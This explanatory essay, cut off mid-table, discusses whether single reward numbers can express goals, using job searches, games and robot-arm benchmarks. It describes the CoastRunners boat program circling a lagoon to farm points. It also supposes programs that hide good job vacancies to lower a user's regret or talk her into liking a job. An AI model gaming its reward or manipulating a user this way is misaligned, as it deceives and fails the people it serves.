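Suppose the searcher is an accountant with two offers. A firm 50 minutes away offers £38,000 and a permanent contract. A hospice 10 minutes away offers £31,000 for a post that depends on a grant. She liked her potential colleagues at the hospice interview and thinks the work there matters more.

The commute is easy to convert into money. Working at the firm would add 40 minutes to her journey each way, according to a map, which is 293 hours over 220 working days. If she values an hour at £15, that is £4,400 a year, but she has to choose the £15 herself.

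The value of job security is partly a matter of fact. In McCall's more general model, each job has an uncertain length as well as a wage. In the uniform example, suppose a job pays 0.8 but has a one in ten chance of ending each period, which would leave her where she is after refusing an offer. Its value $V$ satisfies $V = 0.8 + 0.9\,(0.9V + 0.1h)$. With $h$ at 6.27, $V$ is 7.18, the same as a permanent job that pays 0.72. The insecurity is therefore equivalent to a pay cut of 0.08 per period, before counting any worry it causes her. Suppose a similar calculation shows that the insecurity of the hospice's grant is equivalent to losing £400 a year. The firm is then ahead by £3,000, before counting colleagues and meaning.

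At this point she may have no figure to give. Philosophers distinguish two possible reasons: the jobs may be *incommensurable*, meaning that no common unit measures both, or *incomparable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who points out that a stick can be greater than a billiard ball only in some respect, such as mass or length. Similarly, the hospice is better for meaning and the firm is better for pay, so she has to choose a respect in which to compare them before she can say which is better. Sometimes that choice is enough to settle the matter. If she has to save a deposit for a flat within three years, she should take the job at the firm.

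If she can't say which job is better for her life as a whole, the offers may be equally good. She can test this by imagining that the firm adds £500 to its offer. If the offers were exactly equal before, the extra money would make the firm's offer better, so if she is still just as unsure, they weren't equal. Chang thinks options like these can be "on a par", a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

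In 1962 the game theorist Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without the completeness axiom, which he thought was too demanding. We can picture such preferences by giving the searcher a range of prices instead of the single price in the standard theory. Suppose she can say only that colleagues and meaning are worth somewhere between £1,000 and £6,000 a year to her. At the low end the firm is better by £2,000, and at the high end the hospice is better by £3,000, so she has no preference. If the firm offered an extra £500, she would still have none, because each job would still be better at one end of the range. If it offered an extra £4,000, she would prefer the firm, because it would be better at every price in the range. A reward can't reproduce preferences that are definite in many cases and missing in others, because any two returns are either equal or ranked. *Beyond Preferences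 in AI Alignment* (2024) makes the same criticism of utility functions.

### What her choice reveals

Economists have a good reply to this, which is that her choice will show how much she values colleagues and meaning. She needs the income, so she will take one of the jobs. If she takes the hospice job, colleagues and meaning were worth at least £3,000 to her, whatever she said about them. If she would have switched for another £10,000, they were worth less than £13,000. Enough choices of this kind will narrow the price as far as anyone likes. People make such trades all the time, and someone who calls meaning priceless will often leave for a large enough raise.

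The reply assumes that each choice reflects a preference she already had. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) examines what happens without that assumption. It models a person who has two utility functions and, when forced to choose, weights them at random each time. Suppose that each time the accountant has to choose, she settles on a price between £1,000 and £6,000, with every price equally likely. She then picks the hospice 60% of the time. After the firm adds £500, she picks it 50% of the time. If she faces both choices, there is a 20% chance that she picks the firm at first and the hospice after the firm has raised its offer.

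An observer who assumes completeness would call that a mistake. The observer would also fit a price of about £3,500 to her answers, since at that amount she chooses each option equally often. This price predicts her choices quite well on average, but she has no such price. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* objects that the forced question makes a fully rational person look irrational. The objection applies to much of the data that developers use to fit AI systems to human values, since people comparing two answers usually can't say the answers are incomparable.

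Forced choices alone can't show whether a person has one true price, because someone who has one but makes random errors would produce the same pattern. Researchers have to design experiments that distinguish such errors from incomplete preferences. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites two experimental papers, by Cettolin and Riedl (2019) and by Nielsen and Rigotti (2023), as evidence that people do have incomplete preferences. So the economists are right that choices put bounds on a price and help predict the next choice, but they go too far if they infer that the price existed before anyone asked.

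### Whether a reward can leave things open

In reinforcement learning, a reward requires complete preferences, so a designer who expresses a goal as a reward has to reject both incomparability and incommensurability, for abstract virtues like happiness and justice as well as concrete things like a walk on the beach and breakfast. Abel and colleagues want designers to know what they are giving up and to consider other ways of stating goals, such as constraints and logical conditions, but they don't conclude that researchers should abandon rewards.

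Their argument is stronger on incomparability than on incommensurability. Completeness requires only a ranking, not a common unit. Someone can prefer the walk to the breakfast without measuring either, and if her preferences also satisfy the other axioms, the utility theorem constructs the unit from them. But if she cannot rank the two, completeness fails and the theorem cannot construct one.

The best answer to the argument is that a reward needn't copy her preferences so long as it never contradicts them. The designer can pick any price in her range, such as £3,500. The resulting reward agrees with her about every pair she ranks and adds rankings where she has none. She can hardly object to the added rankings, since they violate none of her preferences. Bowling and colleagues cover both the agent's goals and its designer's. This answer suits the designer well, because a program with two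 offers has to do something, so its designer has to choose between them even if the searcher can't.

Filling the gaps can also protect her. Suppose she holds the firm's improved offer, swaps it for the hospice, and then swaps the hospice for the firm's original offer. Neither swap goes against any preference of hers, but she has lost £500 a year for nothing. A program with a fixed price would never do this. (A person could also avoid it by remembering what she has already turned down.)

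The answer works less well if she wants to make the hard choices herself. She could sensibly tell a recruitment agent, "Deal with the clear cases and bring me the rest," but a program given only the £3,500 couldn't follow that instruction, because a single figure doesn't separate the hard cases from the clear ones. The designer would need the whole range. So a single reward can stand in for her preferences when the program has to decide, but it leaves out information she might have wanted the program to use.

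### A job that is good enough

The accountant might not need to compare the two jobs. In papers published from 1955 to 1957, the economist Herbert Simon argued that people often *satisfice*, meaning that they search until something meets their standard and then stop. If she requires £30,000, less than an hour's travel and at least a year's contract, both jobs meet her standard. She takes whichever she finds first, without having to decide how much pay meaningful work is worth to her.

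She behaves just like McCall's worker, who also takes the first offer above a threshold, but she sets hers differently. McCall's worker calculates 0.63 from the whole distribution of wages. Simon argued that people can't process enough information to do that kind of calculation, so they use a standard they find acceptable.

*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that no scalar reward can represent satisficing. It is mainly about evolution, where it treats survival as a matter of being good enough, and it claims that such a criterion allows no complete ordering. That claim doesn't hold for the accountant, because "acceptable or not" is a complete ordering with two levels and many ties. A reward of 1 for any acceptable job and 0 for the rest represents it.

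The reward doesn't express her willingness to stop. A program that maximises it will maximise the *probability* of an acceptable job. If 50 applications give a 99% chance, it will send 50 more to raise that to 99.5%, for the same reason that the program in the airport example would spend the night in the terminal. The designer can subtract a penalty for each application, but then has to decide how large it should be, which is the kind of calculation the satisficer had hoped to avoid.

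### Graduates who wanted the best job

Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz (2006), in *Doing Better but Feeling Worse*, compared maximisers and satisficers in a real job search. They recruited 548 final-year students from 11 colleges and universities and surveyed them in November 2001, February 2002 and May 2002, as they went from first applications to accepted offers. In the first survey, the students rated themselves from 1 to 9 on 11 statements about maximising, such as whether they keep checking other radio stations when they quite like what is on. The researchers then split the students at the median score into maximisers and satisficers.

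| | Maximisers | Satisficers |
|---|---|---|
| Average starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
| Satisfaction with the accepted job (1 to 9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in the last survey (1 to 9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |

The maximisers earned 20% more but were about a third of a standard deviation less satisfied. They also felt worse about the search in all three surveys. These differences remained when Iyengar and colleagues controlled for grades, university rank, subject and several other factors. Maximisers still reported less satisfaction at the same salary, and salary did not significantly predict satisfaction.

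Two habits statistically accounted for the lower satisfaction. Maximisers fantasised more about jobs they weren't pursuing and were more likely to wish they had pursued more options. They also relied more on company rankings, family advice and comparisons with other students, which explained part of their higher pay.

The study is correlational, and only 56% of the students answered the last survey. The salary and satisfaction analyses seem to rest on about 125 people, judging by their degrees of freedom. Most of the students were rating jobs they had accepted but not yet started. Iyengar and colleagues also point out that salary was their only objective measure of success, so the maximisers could have ended up with worse colleagues or fewer prospects. *Too Many Doors, and Too Few*, a later study of career decisions among young Chinese adults, distinguishes two parts of maximising, wanting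 the best outcome and comparing every alternative. It reports that the comparing accounts for most of maximising's link with regret and dissatisfaction.

Even so, the result is awkward for anyone who wants to use pay as the reward. The maximisers' way of searching was clearly better when judged by salary, a clean number that comes with every job offer, but worse when judged by the students' own ratings.

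A graduate's satisfaction rating isn't the true reward either, because she may give a low rating to a job that suits her very well if she keeps imagining other jobs. A program that maximised her rating might learn to hide good vacancies so that she had less to regret, though most people would want to know about them. Neither the salary nor the rating is exactly what people want, and someone still has to say how much each should count.

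### Minimum pay, risk and a job she could leave

Suppose the accountant does have a definite preference between every pair of plans, based on several aims at once. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, work out when a single Markov reward can express such a goal. They require the reward to rank all policies correctly, not just put the best one first, because training rarely finds the best policy and the reward has to order the ones it does find.

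Let $R_1, \dots, R_k$ be separate rewards, perhaps one for pay and one for meaning, and let $J_i(\pi)$ be the expected return of policy $\pi$ under $R_i$. A goal is any rule that turns these $k$ numbers into a ranking of policies. Skalse and Abate prove that if any Markov reward produces this ranking, in the same environment and with the same discount factor, then some weighted sum does:

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} w_i\, R_i(s,a)$$

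So if no fixed weights work, no Markov reward will work either. This excludes many ordinary-sounding rules, such as putting pay first and using meaning only to break ties, judging a plan by its weakest aspect, or reaching a minimum on pay and then maximising meaning. A Markov reward can express the last of these only when pay and meaning rank all policies identically, when no policy gets above the minimum, or when none falls below it.

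Suppose a university careers office has to keep its graduates' average starting salary at £30,000 or more, and otherwise wants their work to be as meaningful as possible. It can place them in firms that pay £40,000 and score 4 for meaning, or in hospices that pay £24,000 and score 9. The best policy sends 37.5% of them to firms, which brings the average salary to exactly £30,000. Now give each placement a reward, $r_F$ for a firm and $r_H$ for a hospice. If a fraction $p$ go to firms, the average reward is $p\,r_F + (1-p)\,r_H$, which is a straight line in $p$. If the two rewards are equal, every split ties. Otherwise the average is highest with everyone in firms or everyone in hospices, so no choice of rewards makes 37.5% the single best split.

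A scalar reward can work for a single job seeker who requires her job to pay at least £30,000. The reward is 0 for any job that pays less and the meaning score for any other job. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because her minimum applies to each outcome, while the office's applies to an average. The office could also use a scalar reward if it added the average salary so far to the state, much as the traveller's designer added the location of her car.

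A related difficulty arises if she says that no salary would make her work for a tobacco company. If she means it strictly, this violates the continuity axiom. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences like these need a reward with two components, where the second counts only when the first is tied. But to refuse strictly, she would have to turn down any recruitment agency with even a one-in-a-million chance of landing her in that job, however good its other vacancies. If she would use the agency, her objection is very strong but can be outweighed, and a single number is enough to represent it.

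Skalse and Abate's second class of goals involves aversion to risk. In their example, most people prefer a guaranteed $900,000 to an even chance of $2,000,000 or nothing, though the gamble has the higher average. Economists describe this with a utility that rises ever more slowly with money, such as the square root of the amount. Skalse and Abate prove that if the discount factor γ is at least 0.5 and two Markov rewards rank all histories the same way, then one return is the other multiplied by a positive number, plus a constant. So no second Markov reward can have a return equal to the square root of the original return.

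Suppose the accountant cares about the square root of her total pay over two years, and each year pays either 1 or 4. Two bad years are worth 1.41 and two good years 2.83, for a sum of 4.24. A bad year and a good year are worth 2.24 in either order, so the two orders sum to 4.47. A reward that depends only on the current year's pay must give both pairs the same combined return, as with the four ways of getting to the airport and back, so it can't match her preferences. Rewarding the square root of each year's pay suits someone who spends everything she earns within the year. If the accountant has savings, how much risk she should take depends on how much she has saved, so the state has to include her savings.

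The third class of tasks concerns what remains possible. "Find me a job I could leave" requires that she be able to leave, whether or not she ever does. Two contracts might give her identical working days for ten years, though only one bars her from working for any competitor. Skalse and Abate call such tasks *modal*. Formally, the reward depends on the state, the action and the *transition function*, which describes what would happen after every possible action. They prove that in any one environment, some ordinary reward ranks policies the same way as the modal reward. No single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the modal reward's dependence on the transition function makes no real difference.

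For the accountant, a designer could list the contract clauses that would stop her from leaving and penalise each one. But the list would be based on one country's employment law, so it would be wrong after she moved abroad or the law changed. Skalse and Abate think relying on such a list defeats the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is meant for environments that nobody has described in advance. That objection seems a little harsh for contracts, since lawyers already analyse them for such clauses. It is more convincing for other things that could keep her in a job, like a skill that no other employer needs.

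Programs can still pursue such goals. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms that handle minimum requirements, risk aversion and some modal tasks, but these algorithms don't rely on a single ordinary Markov reward.

### When the search changes the searcher

So far the accountant has known what she wants from the start. Many people settle for less as a search goes on, and this may be because their beliefs about the available offers have changed, not their aims. McCall sketches a searcher who learns about the wage distribution from the offers she sees, and QuantEcon's *Job Search VIII* develops a model of this kind. In the uniform example, someone who discovers that offers only go up to 0.8 should lower her threshold from 0.63 to 0.50, even though her reward hasn't changed.

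Thresholds can rise for a similar reason. In *Job Search, Matching Information, and the Behavior of Reservation Wages*, Brian McCall considers jobs that workers can fully evaluate only after starting. The best plan is to try the more uncertain jobs first and accept them at lower wages, since they might turn out very well.

Krueger and Mueller (2016) followed unemployed workers in New Jersey and found that their reservation wages started higher and fell more slowly than a calibrated search model predicts. They suggest that many workers misjudge their prospects or stay anchored to their previous wage, in which case a program that copied these workers' reservation wages would also copy their mistakes.

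A real change of aim is harder to deal with. Suppose the accountant begins by wanting money, spends an afternoon at the hospice, and comes away wanting to work there. A reward based on what she wanted at the start would favour plans that kept her away from the hospice. But if the reward is for satisfying whatever she wants at the end, the program could earn it by talking her into liking the first job available. The designer has to decide which of her wishes count and which influences on them are fair, since her original request to "find me a job" doesn't specify either.

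An offer may take months to arrive, so the program needs some feedback in the meantime. Interviews come sooner and are easy to count, but a designer who compared strategies by interviews could miss a difference in pay. In the study by Iyengar and colleagues, maximisers didn't get significantly more interviews or offers than satisficers, so neither count explained the 20% difference in pay between the two groups.

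Training on the count is riskier than measuring with it. Suppose McCall's worker again gets offers between 0 and 1, and the designer adds a reward of 0.5 for each period she spends interviewing. This has the same effect as an unemployment benefit of 0.5. It raises her threshold from 0.63 to 0.76, and she sees about 4.2 offers before accepting one, up from 2.7. If the designer raises the reward to 1, no wage is worth more than another interview, and she never needs to take a job.

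## Games and the scores that come with them

A designer has to ask a job seeker or a traveller which trade-offs she would accept. Games seem to make this unnecessary, because the rules determine who wins and often provide a running score. Games should therefore be the activities most likely to come with their own reward.

### Winning at Go, and winning by a lot

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and compete to control the larger area. They count their points at the end, and under Chinese rules White gets an extra 7.5 for having moved second. The half point prevents a tie. The rules therefore supply two signals, the winner and the margin.

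AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from the winner alone. A win gave +1 and a loss −1, whatever the margin, so maximising the expected return meant maximising the chance of winning. Suppose a program is ahead and has two moves to choose from:

| Move | If it works | Chance | If it fails | Expected margin | Expected ±1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
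| Solid | Win by 1.5 | 99% | Lose by 10.5 | 1.4 | 0.98 |
| Ambitious | Win by 20.5 | 80% | Lose by 10.5 | 14.3 | 0.60 |

AlphaGo's win-or-lose reward favours the solid move, while a reward equal to the margin favours the ambitious one. This is why AlphaGo, once ahead, would give up points that a human player might have kept, and win narrowly. When the program is behind, the win-or-lose reward can favour the riskier move. Suppose quiet play is certain to lose by 3.5 points, while an invasion wins by 0.5 one time in ten and otherwise loses by 30.5. The win-or-lose reward favours the invasion because it offers the only chance of winning, whereas the margin reward favours quiet play because its average loss is smaller.

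In a Go tournament, a win by half a point counts as much as any other win, so it was right to reward AlphaGo only for winning or losing. If two friends play for a pound a point, the reward should be the margin. Both numbers come from the rules of the game, but which one to use as the reward depends on why the players are playing.

If the aim is just to win, though, and the game has only two outcomes, every reward that puts a win above a loss ranks policies by their chance of winning, so there is nothing left to choose. "Win this game" therefore gets a yes to all three questions, unlike the flight or the job. With a third outcome, the ranking can depend on how many points each outcome earns. Suppose a football team can play safe for a certain draw, or attack and win or lose with equal chances. When English league clubs got two points for a win and one for a draw, both plans earned one point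 on average. Since 1981 a win has earned three points, so attacking now earns 1.5 on average, while the draw still earns 1. People also chose White's 7.5 points in Go. Japanese rules give White 6.5, which can turn a narrow loss for Black into a win.

### Why DQN ignored the size of Atari rewards

Games for the Atari 2600, a home console from the 1970s, usually show a score on the screen. In 2015, DeepMind researchers published DQN (short for deep Q-network), which learned to play dozens of these games with the same settings for all of them. The obvious reward is the increase in the score at each frame, which *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes as the starting point for DQN.

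The size of rewards varies widely between games. In Pong no reward is larger than 1, while a ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600. DQN learns by adjusting its estimates of future reward, and larger rewards cause larger adjustments. Van Hasselt, Guez and colleagues (2016), in *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, measured the typical size of these adjustments in 57 games, using a close relative of DQN and the original scores. The typical size varied by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could suit every game.

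DQN's designers therefore clipped the rewards, cutting anything above 1 down to 1 and raising anything below −1 to −1. Atari points come in whole numbers, so only −1, 0 and 1 remain. Suppose a Ms. Pac-Man player has time either to catch one ghost or to eat five pellets, worth 10 points each:

| Option | Points | Clipped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Catch the ghost | 1,600 | 1 |
| Eat five pellets | 50 | 5 |

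Clipping the reward makes leaving the ghost alone the better option, even though catching it leads to a higher score. Dividing every reward by 1,600 would also have kept the numbers small, without changing which option is better. But the designers would have needed to know the largest reward in advance and use a different divisor for each game, and they wanted one program that worked without such adjustments.

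*On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that if every reward is larger than 1, clipping makes the program maximise how often it scores rather than how much. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this fits the way many Atari games are designed. So clipping worked well partly because it built in an assumption that happened to suit the games.

van Hasselt and colleagues replaced clipping with a method called Pop-Art, which tracks the typical size of the returns during training and rescales what the network learns from. The real score can then serve as the reward. In Ms. Pac-Man, the clipped program had treated ghosts like pellets, and the new one learned to hunt them and scored higher. Over the 57 games, Pop-Art did at least as well as clipping on 32. The median improvement was only 0.4% but the mean was 34%, so the real score made little difference to a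 typical game and a great deal to a few.

In some games, a program trained on the real score ended with fewer points than one trained on clipped rewards. In Time Pilot, the Pop-Art program, which used the real score, learned to shoot down a mothership quickly, which earned many points and moved it to the next level. The clipped program ignored the mothership, shot at anything that moved, and ended with a higher total. van Hasselt and colleagues attributed this partly to the discount factor of 0.99, which made both programs ignore anything more than a dozen or so seconds ahead. Like clipping, the discount was added by the designers, and the game's final score counts late points in full.

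Reward clipping has mostly fallen out of use. Several later Atari programs, including Agent57 in 2020, leave rewards unclipped and handle large ones by compressing the estimates they learn.

### The boat that went round in circles

DQN's designers wanted to maximise the game score, but they altered it. In the other well-known case from those years, researchers left the score unchanged and then found that a high score wasn't what they wanted.

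OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes a program trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, but OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect that aim. The program found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, timing its turns to hit them as they came back. Despite catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

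Someone has to decide how large a bonus for finishing should be, and nobody who says "finish the race" has a figure in mind. Suppose a player can hit three targets every ten seconds in the lagoon, while an ordinary race ends after two minutes and 40 targets. In a five-minute session the lagoon yields 90 targets, so finishing scores higher only if the bonus is worth more than 50 targets. In an hour-long session, the bonus has to be worth more than 1,040.

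DeepMind (2020) treats the targets as a shaped reward, meaning partial credit on the way to a goal, which changed the best policy. Partial credit can do this unless it is "potential-based". Roughly, that means going backwards costs as much as going forwards earned, so a full circle earns nothing. (Designers of robot rewards have to watch for the same thing.)

This diagnosis is helpful, but it wrongly suggests that the researchers added the targets to help the program along. The targets came with the game, whose makers presumably expected players to want to win the race anyway. For someone who only wants the highest score, circling in the lagoon is good play. The game did supply a signal, but it fitted a different goal from OpenAI's.

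One of OpenAI's suggested remedies was to train on many similar games and infer a "common sense" reward, since racing games, for example, are usually about finishing the race. Human players do something close to this when they start a new game. OpenAI also recognized that a program trained on many games where leaving the road carries a small penalty might apply the same penalty where leaving the road is a disaster.

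### Diamonds in Minecraft

Minecraft players can dig, build and make tools as they like in a randomly generated world of blocks, with no race to win. Researchers chose getting a diamond as an objective and held competitions on it from 2019 to 2021. A player first needs wood for a wooden pickaxe, then stone for a better one, and then iron for one that can dig out a diamond.

A single reward for the diamond would match this goal exactly, but a program could hardly learn from it. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) reports that experienced players take 20 minutes on average to get one, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. The program in the paper uses a discount factor of 0.997. If each action counts as a step, a reward of 1 that far away is worth about $5 \times 10^{-32}$ at the start. A beginner playing at random would also be very unlikely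 to find a diamond.

So researchers added rewards for various milestones along the way. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) describes the competition task, in which a player earns a reward the first time it obtains each item, and the rewards grow exponentially towards the diamond. That paper changed the scheme to reward repeat items too, until the player has as many as it needs. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) used 12 milestones, each rewarded once per episode, to train DreamerV3, the first program to collect diamonds without human data or a curriculum. *EviCraft* (2026), which tests Minecraft players rather than training them, has 22 milestones and scores a run by the most valuable one it reaches. A diamond is worth 150 and a diamond pickaxe 170. The pickaxe takes three diamonds, so the second and third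 diamonds and the crafting together add 20.

The points given for each milestone can change which way of playing scores highest. Suppose a careful player makes an iron pickaxe in 50% of games and finds a diamond in 2%, while a hasty player manages 40% and 5%. If each milestone is worth 1 point, the careful player averages 0.52 points per game and the hasty one 0.45. If the diamond is worth 4 points instead, the hasty player leads by 0.60 to 0.58. When the goal is to get a diamond, the hasty player is better, so a researcher who gives too many points for pickaxes could train the wrong policy.

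The 2025 program, Dreamer 4, avoids setting this exchange rate between pickaxes and diamonds. It learned from 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without playing the game during training. Hafner and colleagues defined 20 tasks, each with a reward only for success, and used events logged in the recordings to tell when a player had completed one. At test time, they gave the program tasks in a fixed order that leads to the diamond, which a person still had to write. Over 1,000 hour-long episodes, the program succeeded more than 90% of the time at each step up to the stone pickaxe. It made an iron pickaxe in 29% of episodes and got a diamond in 0.7%.

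Milestone rewards may be only a convenience for particular training methods. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with Mirror, an agent that doesn't use these task rewards. After about ten million steps, Mirror made an iron pickaxe in 8.6% of episodes and DreamerV3 in 1.7%, although neither found a diamond. Mirror's figure comes from only 11 successes in 128 episodes, and DreamerV3's is a reading from a published graph, so the true gap could be somewhat smaller or larger.

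### When the player has to work out the goal

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Players get no instructions and no description of what counts as winning, according to the foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). They see a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells and can press a few keys, click on a cell or undo their last move. The prompt for language models begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win."

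The games still supply a signal. As *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026) notes, players can see their progress through the levels, so they find out when they have completed one. A reinforcement learning program could take each completed level as a reward of 1. However, the foundation's standard was that random play should solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts, so the reward would rarely arrive by luck. (Opening levels serve as tutorials and can be easier. Random play wins one of them once in 355 attempts.)

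People can solve the games without that much luck. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them solved completely. The designers relied on things almost everyone understands, such as objects that block each other and characters that seem to have a goal. Players can use these to guess what a level is about, then test the guess.

The player discovers the goal here because a game designer put it there and checked that strangers could find it. Nobody has done this for the accountant choosing between two job offers.

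The foundation also had to decide how to score the players, and it calls its choice "opinionated". It could have counted time, computing power or risk, but it counts only actions. If a good human player completes a level in $h$ actions and the program takes $a$, the program's score for the level is

$$S = \min\left(1.15,\ \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The square is meant to penalize waste, and it can change which program ranks first. Suppose a human needs 12 actions on each of two equally weighted levels. One program takes 20 on both, and another takes 12 on the first and 120 on the second. Without the square, the steady program wins by 0.60 to 0.55. With it, the uneven one wins by 0.51 to 0.36. The instruction "Your goal is to win" doesn't determine which program played better.

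### Games that people made up

Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs*, studied how people create goals. They let participants explore a simulated child's bedroom full of balls, blocks and other objects. Each participant had to invent a single-player game for the room, with a scoring system, and the researchers kept 98 of the games. The games mostly involved throwing balls and stacking blocks, though a few involved throwing blocks and none involved stacking balls.

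The researchers then translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Each program specifies what the player has to do and how many points it earns, and can also specify how to set up the room and when the game ends. The program calculates a player's score from a recording of them playing. In one game, the player has to throw a block from the rug onto the desk without stepping off the rug or breaking anything on the desk, so the reward for a landing depends on what happened before it. The software keeps track of the player's progress to check such conditions.

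The points in a game like this are part of its rules, whereas $M$ at the airport reflected how the traveller felt. Suppose the inventor gives 1 point for hitting the bin from the rug and 3 from the door, and a player hits 80% of the time from the rug and 30% from the door. The door is then the better place to stand, averaging 0.9 points a throw against 0.8 from the rug. If a hit from the door scored only 2, the rug would be better. The inventor might prefer one version, but neither is mistaken, because changing the points makes a different game. An app that guesses $M$, by contrast, can be wrong about how much the traveller minds.

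Davidson and colleagues also built a model that generates games. They trained it to score the 98 real games above scrambled versions of them, using 89 features such as whether a game's parts fit together. It then produced new games by repeatedly altering and recombining programs and keeping the best of each type. A hundred other people rated a selection of real and generated games without knowing which were which. Ratings of generated games that were the same type as a participant's game did not differ significantly from those of real games on any of seven measures, including fun, creativity and how human the game seemed. Generated games of new types scored about 1.4 points lower than real ones on the five-point scale for how human they seemed. The raters didn't agree with each other much, so the lack of a significant difference in the first comparison is weaker evidence that the games were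 alike than it may seem.

One generated game multiplies the number of successes by 0.4, for no apparent reason. If successes are the only way to score, the multiplier doesn't affect how anyone should play, though a person would be unlikely to include it.

The study is good evidence that people can put a score on a playful goal when asked. It can't show that their goals had scores beforehand, because the instructions required one. Davidson and colleagues reply that any goal can have a score, since achieving it can always be rewarded. That is true, but such a score is like the reward of 1 for boarding the plane, which didn't specify how long to wait at the gate. Davidson and colleagues also left out games that needed too much interpretation, and they doubt that a goal like "I want to do well in school" would translate into a single program.

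A year earlier, two of the same researchers, Davidson and Gureckis (2024), argued in *Toward Complex and Structured Goals in Reinforcement Learning* that reward maximisation is too limited an account of a goal, both for people who give goals to machines and for agents that set their own. Their programs do produce rewards, and Abel and Ho see them as consistent with Sutton's reward hypothesis. But the programs also have structure that a single number lacks, and this structure matters when goals change or combine.

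Abel and Ho illustrate combining goals with a runner who wants to run the Boston marathon and avoid injury. Suppose a designer is given each goal as a reward of 1 for success and adds the two rewards. The runner then earns 1 for staying home, and also 1 for finishing with a torn ligament. The runner wants both goals met together, which a program can express with the word "and". A reward of 1 for finishing uninjured and 0 for everything else would work just as well, but to write it the designer has to know what the two original numbers stood for.

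## Robot arms, written rewards and goal images

The task "put the block in the bin" is about as simple as a throwing game, but it doesn't come with points, which a game's inventors can assign to each throw. In a simulation, a program can at least read the block's position. On a real robot, even this kind of measurement takes equipment. *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* (Singh, 2019) mentions, for example, thermal cameras for tracking fluids.

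A reward of 1 for a block in the bin and 0 otherwise would match the instruction, but an untrained arm would hardly ever earn it. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) made a simulated arm move at random for 600,000 attempts at each of three tasks, including moving a block from one bin to another, and it never succeeded. Designers therefore usually write a longer reward function.

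### The Meta-World reward code

Meta-World is a widely used set of 50 simulated tasks for a single robot arm, which Yu, Quillen and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-World*, introduced. In a lecture, Eysenbach (2025), in *Self-Supervised Agents*, shows part of its reward code for picking up an object and placing it, as an example of how hard rewards are to specify. The code contains these parts, with distances in metres converted to centimetres:

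| Part | What the code measures or checks | Does the instruction ask for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching | A penalty equal to the distance between the fingers and the block | No |
| Approaching from above | Until the fingers are within 6 cm of the block horizontally, the penalty is the horizontal distance plus any change in the hand's height | No |
| Grasping | Within 5 cm of the block, a bonus of up to 0.02 for closing the fingers | No |
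| Lifting | Whether the block has come within 1 cm of a target height | No |
| Dropping | Whether the block is back down, and more than 2 cm from both the fingers and the goal | No |
| Placing | Whether the block is low and within 5 cm of the goal point in each horizontal direction | Roughly |

Only the last row comes from the instruction "put the block in the bin". The other rows describe one way to do the job, but a robot that flicked the block in would also have followed the instruction. Yu and colleagues say they shaped the rewards this way so that existing algorithms could learn each task.

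These extra terms can create new problems. Suppose the hand approaches the block horizontally, 15 cm above it. The reaching penalty shrinks steadily to 0.06, then jumps to 0.16 when the code switches to the straight-line distance. It doesn't fall below 0.06 again until the hand is within 6 cm of the block. This jump comes from the way the reward was written rather than from the task itself. A program that maximised only its next reward would hover just short of the point where the formula changes, though one that plans further ahead can get past it.

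*Meta-World+* (McLean, Chatzaroulas and colleagues, 2025) describes how the first version of the rewards, V1, guides the arm through a sequence of movements. The gripper moves above the object and opens, goes down, closes, rises high enough to clear any wall, moves above the goal, and comes down. The designers wrote this sequence for a task with a wall in the way, and made the other rewards by removing steps. For some tasks, maximising the resulting reward never led to a high success rate.

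The V1 code also records that the gripper has closed on the object, so that later rewards can depend on it. As with the car left at the airport, this information has to be added to the state.

The benchmark's developers later wrote a second version of the rewards, V2, for all 50 tasks. They wanted the rewards to depend only on the current situation and to avoid producing movements that were obviously made just to raise the reward. Each V2 reward combines several conditions, such as "the gripper is holding the object". A condition contributes a value between 0 and 1, and drops out of the calculation once it is fully met. The developers also wanted PPO, a standard training algorithm, to learn each task within 20 million steps, and could add conditions until it did. PPO reached a success rate of about 90% on at least 45 of the tasks.

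So the developers fitted the reward to the learning algorithm as well as to the task, and with a different algorithm they might have chosen different numbers for the same block and bin. They found that a maximum reward of 10 per step worked much better than a maximum of 1, although multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is better.

Anyone who uses Meta-World can now switch between the two versions with a setting, as Meta-World's *Reward Functions*, a page of its documentation, explains. For the pick-and-place task, V1 reaches about 1,200 per step and V2 reaches 10. McLean and colleagues trained the same methods on both and measured how often they succeeded on a set of ten tasks:

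| Training method | Success with V1 | Success with V2 |
|---|---|---|
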